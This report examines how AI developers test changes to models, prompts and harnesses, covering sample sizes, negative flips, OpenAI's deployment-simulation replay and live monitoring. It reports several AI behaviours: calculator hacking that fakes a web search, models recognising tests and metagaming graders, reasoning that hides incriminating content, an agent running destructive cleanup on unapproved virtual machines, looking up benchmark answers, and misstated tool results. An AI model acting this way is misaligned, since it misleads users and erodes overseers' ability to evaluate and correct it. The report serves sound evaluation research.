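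Adding users to a test doesn't help if the developer stops watching each of them before the fault can appear. The 3/p rule applies only if every session has some chance of showing the fault. Claude Code's stale-session bug required an hour of idleness, so p was zero for ten-minute sessions, and a million of them would not have revealed it. The developer should count only sessions that have met the fault's trigger condition, and the soak must last for the idle hour plus the time it takes for the damage to appear and for someone to report it. A three-day soak can miss a fault that appears only in weekly jobs, even if the soak covers all traffic.

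Engineers can sometimes trigger the condition sooner. In a test environment, they could reduce the idle threshold from an hour to a second, resume the session and check several turns in a row. This takes a minute, but they have to suspect that idle time matters. To find conditions nobody suspects, they have to keep some users on the new version long enough for ordinary work to include overnight breaks, weekends and the end of a month.

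## Controlled experiments on small changes

The size of test a developer needs depends on how strongly models react to small changes. Researchers measure this by altering one thing and holding the rest fixed. Most use public benchmarks, so it is often unclear whether users would notice the same effects.

### Wording, format and length

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the whitespace, separators and layout of few-shot prompts, which show a model a few solved examples before the question. According to *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), accuracy varied widely between equally plausible formats, and the best format for one model was a poor predictor of the best format for another.

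The recent experiments most similar to adding a line to a coding agent's prompt are on context files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which hold a project's standing instructions for agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from smaller ones. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter model. Files written by a language model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the smaller ones. On the smaller projects, files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. Chance could easily explain all three differences.

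The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. The model-written files raised the average cost by 20% or more, an increase that a regression suite could miss if it records only passes and failures.

The study could also have missed a small effect on success. Its four agents and 138 tasks gave 552 paired results, with one run each, but detecting a 3-point loss takes about 860 pairs even for a stable system.

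Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models in two of the same agents, using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 17. Each agent tried every task three times with no context file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with reference pages it could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with either kind of help. Codex passed 59% without a file, 57% with the whole file and 53% with the reference pages. Khatri estimated by simulation that a test this small would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so the pass rates are weak evidence about whether context files help.

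Claude Code's behavior changed more visibly. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the reference pages, and it finished about 24% sooner with either the file or the pages. This result comes from at most five tasks, and Khatri noticed it only after the experiment. But it resembles the earlier hypothetical example of a prompt line discouraging needless test runs, and here too the pass rate alone would have missed most of the instruction's effect.

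A longer prompt usually contains more instructions, so a fair test has to separate length from content. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested the two separately by varying the system prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. With the default prompt, the model scored 22.9. Including that prompt twice roughly doubled the input and gave 23.6, within the normal variation between runs. Adding two relevant instructions instead took far less text and gave 36.0, and the full set of added instructions gave 37.5. Each score comes from a single run, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gain of 13 points.

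Prompt changes seem to affect frontier models much less on questions with one right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy was also equivalent to within 2 points in every comparison. However, the frontier models scored 97% to 99%, so the test could have missed a prompt that lowers accuracy only on harder problems.

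Some formats still cause large failures. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on five legal classification tasks with a standard few-shot prompt, while GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were yes. With a simpler prompt that left out the examples, it answered yes 45.5% of the time. The effect of a format can also depend on the task. When *Think Fast* (2026) made Opus 4.7 answer in a fixed structure, its score fell on one benchmark and rose slightly on two others.

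Wording seems to matter more when an agent has to decide for itself what to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a pilot of 80 runs in which two models received open-ended prompts that had been reworded without changing their meaning. A Llama model produced something in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings. In one scenario, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. The percentages are rough because each version had only ten runs, but a split of none against ten would almost never occur by chance. A suite of coding tasks wouldn't measure this behaviour.

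Few recent experiments test the order of instructions, and few involve real users. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) comes close to an experiment with real users. It covers two studies in which people talked to the same model about their careers under different system prompts. The team rewrote the prompt after participants found the agent repetitive, but it also recruited different people for the second study, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in the agent's behaviour came from the prompt.

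### The same prompt on different models

Evidence on whether a prompt suits several models comes mostly from experiments that tune a prompt for one model and then test it on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did this with 559 chess puzzles and 49 pairs of models. The transferred prompt raised accuracy in 31 pairs, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two, though these counts include changes that may be noise. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse, which a developer who tested only on Flash Lite before release would have missed.

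*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) condensed the reasoning of four models into written advice, then gave each model either its own advice or another model's. The average gain was 3.5 points with a model's own advice and 1.3 points with another's. On two of the four tasks, the borrowed advice did slight harm on average:

| Task | Gain with own advice (points) | Gain with another model's advice (points) |
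|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Predicting inputs | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting outputs | 0.8 | −0.7 |

Other experiments had similar results. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and then tested them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The gains were generally smaller on those models, and a few tuned prompts did worse than the originals. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts for six models. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one made for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five others. This matters for ablation too, because text that looks redundant on one model may be essential on another.

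Changes to the harness affect models unequally too. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents a tool for reading code by its structure, then removed it without changing the rest of the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B lost 7.8 points and GPT-5-mini lost 5.2. The difference in input tokens was much larger. Without the tool, Qwen3-32B used 41% more because it resorted to reading whole files, while GPT-5-mini used only 7.6% more.

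Anthropic's length limits lowered one score by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so successive models from one company can react alike to the same change. Experiments on other successive models give little reason to rely on this. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt full of constraints raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points but did not help GPT-5, which solved 97 of 100 problems with or without it. The test was small and GPT-5 was already near the maximum score, so the result shows that the benefit disappeared but provides little evidence about whether the prompt could hurt performance.

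Average scores can also hide harm on individual datasets. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested soft prompts, which are learned numbers that take the place of words, on image datasets. Soft prompts trained for Qwen3-VL-8B raised the average score of the newer Qwen3.5-9B by 0.8 points. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets but fell by an average of 3.1 on the other seven.

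The most direct test of successor models is *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026). Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and the paper compares their grades with human ones. Every model received the same two prompts. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the model check the passage against a list of questions. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades on the 2019 queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with UMBRELA but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with EXAM.

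If a team upgrades its model grader between testing the old and new versions of a product, the score may change even if the product's quality hasn't. The team should keep the grader fixed during a comparison and check it against human grades again after an upgrade.

In Khatri's results, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were each borderline for only one agent, meaning that agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Borderline tasks are the most likely to show a small change, so a shared set of tasks may detect small changes better in one model than in another. A developer can keep the shared set for comparison and add borderline tasks chosen for each model.

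Most of these experiments moved a whole tuned prompt, a bigger change than the one or two lines in a typical release. They also used puzzles and short tasks with clear answers. Evidence from real applications is mostly observational. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), the data company Tursio reports that moving its prompts to a new model version took a couple of months the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications switch models and found silent failures in 14 of 180 migrations. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever because its code had turned the retired model's error message into a fixed answer. Comparing the two models on a benchmark would not have exposed this bug.

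### Tasks that a better model gets wrong

A new version can score higher than the old one and still fail tasks that the old one passed, and each such failure is called a negative flip. Xie and colleagues introduced the concept to language processing in 2021, following work on image recognition. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple proposed MUSCLE, an adapter trained to reduce negative flips between model versions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

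Suppose the old version passes 400 of 500 tasks. The new version fails 25 of those 400 but passes 40 of the 100 that the old one failed, so it passes 415 in all. Accuracy has risen by 3 points, and the negative flip rate is 25/400, or 6.25%. The update makes the system worse for a customer whose daily work resembles those 25 tasks.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, the old versions had each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of those problems (10/125).

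They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This can recover correct answers, but it can also lose them, because the old model fails some tasks that the new one passes. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

Yu and colleagues report much larger losses. They write that, with the UMBRELA prompt, GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements, but this figure is consistent with their other results only if it is a share of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini got between 56% and 60% of all judgements right, so GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements.

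The same correction applies to their successful updates. Llama 3.1 agreed with the human grades about 15 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but 6.7% of all judgements went from right to wrong. Llama 3 had been right on only about 23%, so Llama 3.1 lost more than a quarter of its predecessor's correct answers. Smaller updates caused fewer of these losses. With UMBRELA, 2.3% of all judgements went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

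Some of that 2.3% may be noise. Yu's team repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that average agreement hardly changed, but individual answers can change in opposite directions without changing the average. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, harmless changes flipped a similar share of results.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes running each item several times on both versions, then dividing the change in its pass rate by the standard error of that change. If the result exceeds 1.96, the change is probably real. An item that passes 8 of 10 runs before an update and 5 of 10 after it gives 0.3/0.20, or 1.5, so ten runs per version aren't enough to call that drop a regression.

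A negative flip in one component may not reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied upgrades to a retriever, the part of a system that finds passages for the model to read. Here a flip is a query for which the old retriever found a relevant passage among its first ten and the new one didn't. With three new retrievers, only 15% to 21% of these flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already answered wrongly with the old passages. The published counts imply that of the 79 cases it had answered correctly before the upgrade, it got 76 wrong afterward.

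Most work on negative flips concerns new model versions. Little of it covers prompt or harness changes, which Sheng and Lu list as future work. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran models under system prompts tuned for other models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Average accuracy fell by only 1.4%, but the models gave a different answer on nearly one question in ten. Those changes include answers that went from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another.

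None of these studies weights tasks by how often people need them, so a negative flip on an obscure puzzle counts as much as one on a request that thousands of users make daily. Regular users may also have learned which tasks they can safely hand over, and an update that changes which tasks are safe could cause them more trouble than the flip rate reflects.

### How much the test set-up matters

The machine an agent works on can affect its evaluation score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit at all. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the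 strict limit.

Relaxing the resource limit affected the results in two ways. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of runs failed because of the infrastructure, often because a brief spike in memory use shut the environment down. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced these failures to 2.1%, but success barely changed because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The evaluation became easier because the agent could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

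Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. It ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences under 3 points on public leaderboards unless the configurations match. Its engineers have also noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, though they haven't measured this formally.

A developer who tests the old and new prompts on identical machines avoids most of this problem, but it can return if the change affects how many resources the agent uses. The context files in Gloaguen's experiment made agents run more tests. On a machine with tight limits, a prompt line with that effect could cause more crashes and look harmful, even if customers with larger machines would benefit from it. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher cut-off, then checking that scores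 at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

The model itself can also give different answers on identical hardware with the temperature at zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. The order may depend on which other requests the chip is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too. Yu and colleagues add that commercial services may route or split requests differently in ways users can't see.

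Average scores on short judgements vary little between repeated runs. In Yu's three repeats with Gemini, the standard deviation of exact agreement was below 0.1%. Agents' scores vary much more. *SWE-Touch* (2026) ran nine models three times each on SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations from 0.8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 3.5 for Qwen3-Coder, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.8. These figures are rough because each comes from only three runs, and they combine every source of variation. Few recent experiments separate variation caused by the serving software from ordinary sampling variation.

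The agent's access to files and websites during the test may matter even more than its memory limit. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. After Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor changed both conditions together, so these figures don't show which one mattered more. A regression test with this leak could miss a real loss of ability, because an agent whose reasoning had got worse might still find the fix. It could also show an apparent loss of ability when the agent had merely stopped searching the history.

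Faulty tasks also distort the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If those tasks fail whatever the agent does, a 3-point loss on the sound tasks lowers the overall score by only 2.1 points. Broken tasks can also make the score depend on changes that don't matter. Anthropic found that some Terminal-Bench tasks require a script without specifying where to save it, but the test checks only one location. A prompt change that affects where the agent saves files would then change the score.

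Even a well-controlled experiment usually leaves out the user. *SWE-Touch* also ran its tasks in a condition where a user's edits to the code interfere with the agent's work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.8 points lower in this condition, and Qwen3-Coder scored 16.5 points lower. MiniMax M2.7 solved slightly more tasks than the earlier M2.5 without the edits (76.5% against 75.7%), but fewer with them (62.7% against 66.2%). The reversal isn't certain, because each model had only three runs. If it is real, a team that tested this upgrade only on the ordinary benchmark would have recorded a small gain, while customers who edit code alongside the agent got a worse product.

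## Replaying past conversations before release

Replay tests a candidate version on real past conversations, because benchmark tasks leave out much of what users do with a product. OpenAI calls its form of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with what several models did after release. They measured undesired behaviour, such as deception or hateful content, rather than loss of skill.

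### From a stored conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, using conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. It picks user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards everything after it, starting with GPT-5.2's answer. GPT-5.4 writes a new answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the team writes grading instructions for any that seem worth tracking. A model grader checks every answer for each listed behaviour. If 25 answers in 100,000 contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on GPT-5.4's answers to real users and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

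Unlike a benchmark score, a forecast gives the developer a rate to check after release, which makes the method unusual. The developer can use the size of the error to judge how far to trust the next forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were Thinking models, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hasn't done. None covers sycophancy or verbal habits like the goblins, although a developer could add a grader or a word count for either.

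### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 answers per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The GPT-5.4 rates in the paper give about the same median. But they also give about 1.5 for a much cheaper forecast, which is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. A few of the rates, per 100,000 answers, show where the two approaches differ:

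| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, an increase that assuming no change would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

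Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would forecast better than assuming no change, but the results didn't support it. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed counts. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, mostly because of its scores for fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change where behaviour changed a lot. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, who can't identify those categories before release and has only the forecasts to go on. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

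In the best-known result, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The cases came from three releases and all concerned harmful content. In each, the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and OpenAI also had results from a set of deliberately hard prompts for comparison. Across all the tracked categories, replay got the direction right for 84% of changes that large. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure as if it covered all 20 categories.

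The hard prompts are past user requests that made earlier models misbehave. A new model can fail on more of them than the old one and still misbehave less after release, because the prompts are a small and unrepresentative sample of what people ask. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate among real users fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

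The hard prompts predicted the right direction in seven of the 13 cases, or 54%. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any hard prompt, and the paper counts the resulting ties as wrong. Without those three cases, the hard prompts got seven of ten right and replay got nine. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, replay was right in eight of 14 cases and the hard prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

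Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before seeing the outcomes. It later found two errors in the figures for the competing methods. The paper reports the corrected figures, which make both comparisons less favourable to replay.

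### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 showed a new behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. A user who believed ChatGPT had searched the web might trust the answer more, even though the model had consulted no source. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

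Williams and colleagues audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment after the release and concluded that replay would have caught the habit beforehand, though some accounts imply that it actually did. The result still supports the method, because nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance and the old conversations didn't need to contain it. But GPT-5.1 showed the habit often, which made it easy to detect, and the team calls the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

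The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, and it was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the requests were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The test showed that the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replayed answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and has since corrected the mismatch. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

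Developers should therefore replay the current version too and compare its simulated rate with its known real one before trusting a forecast for the next version. Like other tests on separate machines, replay can't reveal faults in the live servers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, weakens any test before release because a model may behave better when it expects a grader to read the answer. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that its model o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), and that this affected how often it misbehaved. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of its answers on alignment tests that contained such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though that stretch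 included no training on such tests.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge an answer. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested. For example, it may avoid a forbidden shortcut only because someone might check the log. Such good behaviour could disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2, and also had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and guess whether it was a test. The table gives percentages of conversations:

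| | Real ChatGPT use | Replay | SWE-Bench (coding) | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls it a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 100 | 99.99 |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0 | 26.80 |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 29.06 | 61.87 |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model. The replayed figures are even lower than the real ones. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and a replay without simulated tools may contain fewer of these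 events.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the candidate has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might detect the difference in style. Some evidence suggests that this isn't yet a problem. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 answers per 100,000, compared with 2.2 in real use.

These measurements also depend on the model writing down its suspicions that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo said the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned, according to the AI news site Transformer. Replay removes the obvious clues that a conversation is a test, but it can't show whether a model has recognised the test without saying so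 in its reasoning.

### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot, because its next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used last month have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could delete the files or leak the data that the test is supposed to protect.

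Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model, the tool simulator, produce the tool results. They tried this with GPT-5.5 as the candidate, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex running GPT-5.4. The simulator had a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time and could run commands there that didn't need the network. It could also consult the original session, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the candidate made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result, including any temporary failure.

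To test how realistic the simulation was, the team showed another model the real and the simulated continuation of a task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time with the plain simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team also removed parts of the set-up in an ablation and found that each source of information seemed to help by itself.

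A judge that can't tell two sessions apart may just be a weak judge. OpenAI repeated the comparison for the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety document it published with that model, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. This judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42% of the time. A better check is whether the simulation predicts behaviour, and it had some success. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them under the names the user gave, so it chose three others without asking and ran destructive cleanup on them.

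OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders for GPT-5.6 relied on the model's reasoning to identify misbehaviour, so if the Astra graders did the same, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour they missed.

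### Rare behaviour, new requests and faulty graders

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 replayed answers have a 37% chance of containing no example, and a developer needs 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the 3/p rule. Detecting a change in how often a rare behaviour occurs can take even more answers. A developer needs about 784,000 from each version to detect a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 with 80% power, if the two versions misbehave in unrelated conversations.

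The audit for unlisted behaviour has a higher detection threshold, because a single odd answer is easy to overlook. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, an audit that finds no new behaviour rules out new misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. Red-teaming, in which people or models try to provoke failures, is better suited to finding rare and severe harm.

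Replay also grades only one new answer per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier answers, and the user's messages respond to those. Suppose a new model is slightly warmer in every answer, and after ten of them a lonely user begins to depend on it. A replay that uses the new model only for the eleventh answer would miss most of this. That might help explain why the forecast rate of answers that encourage emotional dependence was about a third of the observed rate for GPT-5.4 (10.6 against 32.1 per 100,000), although faults in the simulation could also explain it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

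Old conversations contain only the requests that people thought to make of the old model. This caused little error between successive GPT-5 models, but a product that can suddenly work for hours unattended will attract different requests. Recent conversations probably represent the next month better than a long history. The rates of some behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next.

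Grader errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a fault occurs in 10 answers per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 20, the measured rate is 30. If a new version doubles the true rate to 20, the measured rate rises only to 40. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release won't reveal this error, because the same grader produces both figures. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledges its grader for fabricated facts has low precision, meaning many of the answers it flags contain no fabricated facts.

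Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details automatically. For the forecasts, it left out business accounts, API traffic and temporary chats. It also left out conversations with attached files because its software couldn't yet process them. The test would therefore have missed a fault that appears only when an employee uploads a long contract.

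### Developers with little traffic

A company with only a few thousand stored conversations can expect to find only fairly common faults. It could add public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this option in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these with each of five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real fault rates.

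The public WildChat conversations worked better than their age would suggest. Replaying them reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. In the main paper's comparison, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. But WildChat provides little evidence about agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agentic work than in the rest. About two thirds of WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. A company that sells a coding agent would learn more from a few hundred of its own sessions.

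Outsiders can also use WildChat to test models without a developer's private data. They can't repeat OpenAI's main study, though, because checking a forecast requires the real rates after release. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore comes from OpenAI, which built the method and uses it. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

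### Replaying a prompt or harness change

Williams and colleagues changed only the model, and OpenAI likewise used replay to assess new models in its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. These results don't show how well replay would forecast the effect of a new system prompt or harness, but the procedure is easy to adapt. For example, a developer can keep the model fixed, replace the old system prompt with the new one at the start of each stored conversation, and generate an answer with each prompt.

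Comparing two models' simulated answers should be easier than forecasting an exact rate, because both sets of answers share the simulation's faults. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

Prompt changes also seem to need such a test. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt while the models in the study were in use, which may explain some of the variation within a single deployment. OpenAI also reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that unwanted actions can be more pronounced when a system prompt tells the agent to persist.

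Anthropic could have tested its length limits by replaying stored coding sessions. Each affected model would work through the next request with and without the limits, and Anthropic would run the project's own tests on the results. The agent's whole series of tool calls would count as one answer, so the results could reflect any reasoning lost between calls. For each session, the developer would need permission to keep and run the codebase, which many customers won't give. The same kind of replay could compare medium with high effort.

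Replays that test harness changes need a more complete record. A replay could have exposed the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's old reasoning only if it preserved the time between messages, ran each session through the new harness and continued for several turns after the session had been idle for an hour. Sending a stored transcript straight to the model would have bypassed the faulty code.

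## Measurements on systems in use

Requests from live users come without known correct answers, so during a soak period a team can observe only what users do next: whether they keep the agent's code, correct it, press a thumbs-down button or return the next day. Live traffic includes conditions that are hard to replay, such as customers' own machines and sessions that last for days. But user behavior also changes when users take on harder projects, or when they have read that the product got worse and look for evidence of it.

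### Codex, October 2025

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex grew around 15 September 2025, when the company launched the model GPT-5-Codex. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, the head of Codex, reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that neither staff use nor the product's main metrics gave immediate evidence of a problem. OpenAI still assigned a group of engineers to spend a working week solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

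OpenAI first reduced the number of things that could be wrong. It moved all its employees to the set-up that customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags, with 80 more to follow. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, far too many to test. The team also improved the command for sending feedback, so that engineers could trace a complaint to the conversation and the exact hardware that had served it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic had no such way to connect complaints to causes during its own infrastructure faults two months earlier.

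The engineers then ran evaluations on the production servers. They tested each type of hardware, every version of the Codex client since 0.40, web search on and off, and the prompt changes of the previous two months. Some older hardware did slightly worse. The team found no difference from the prompt changes or web search, and client version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't rule out that the evaluations missed a small loss from one of the prompt changes.

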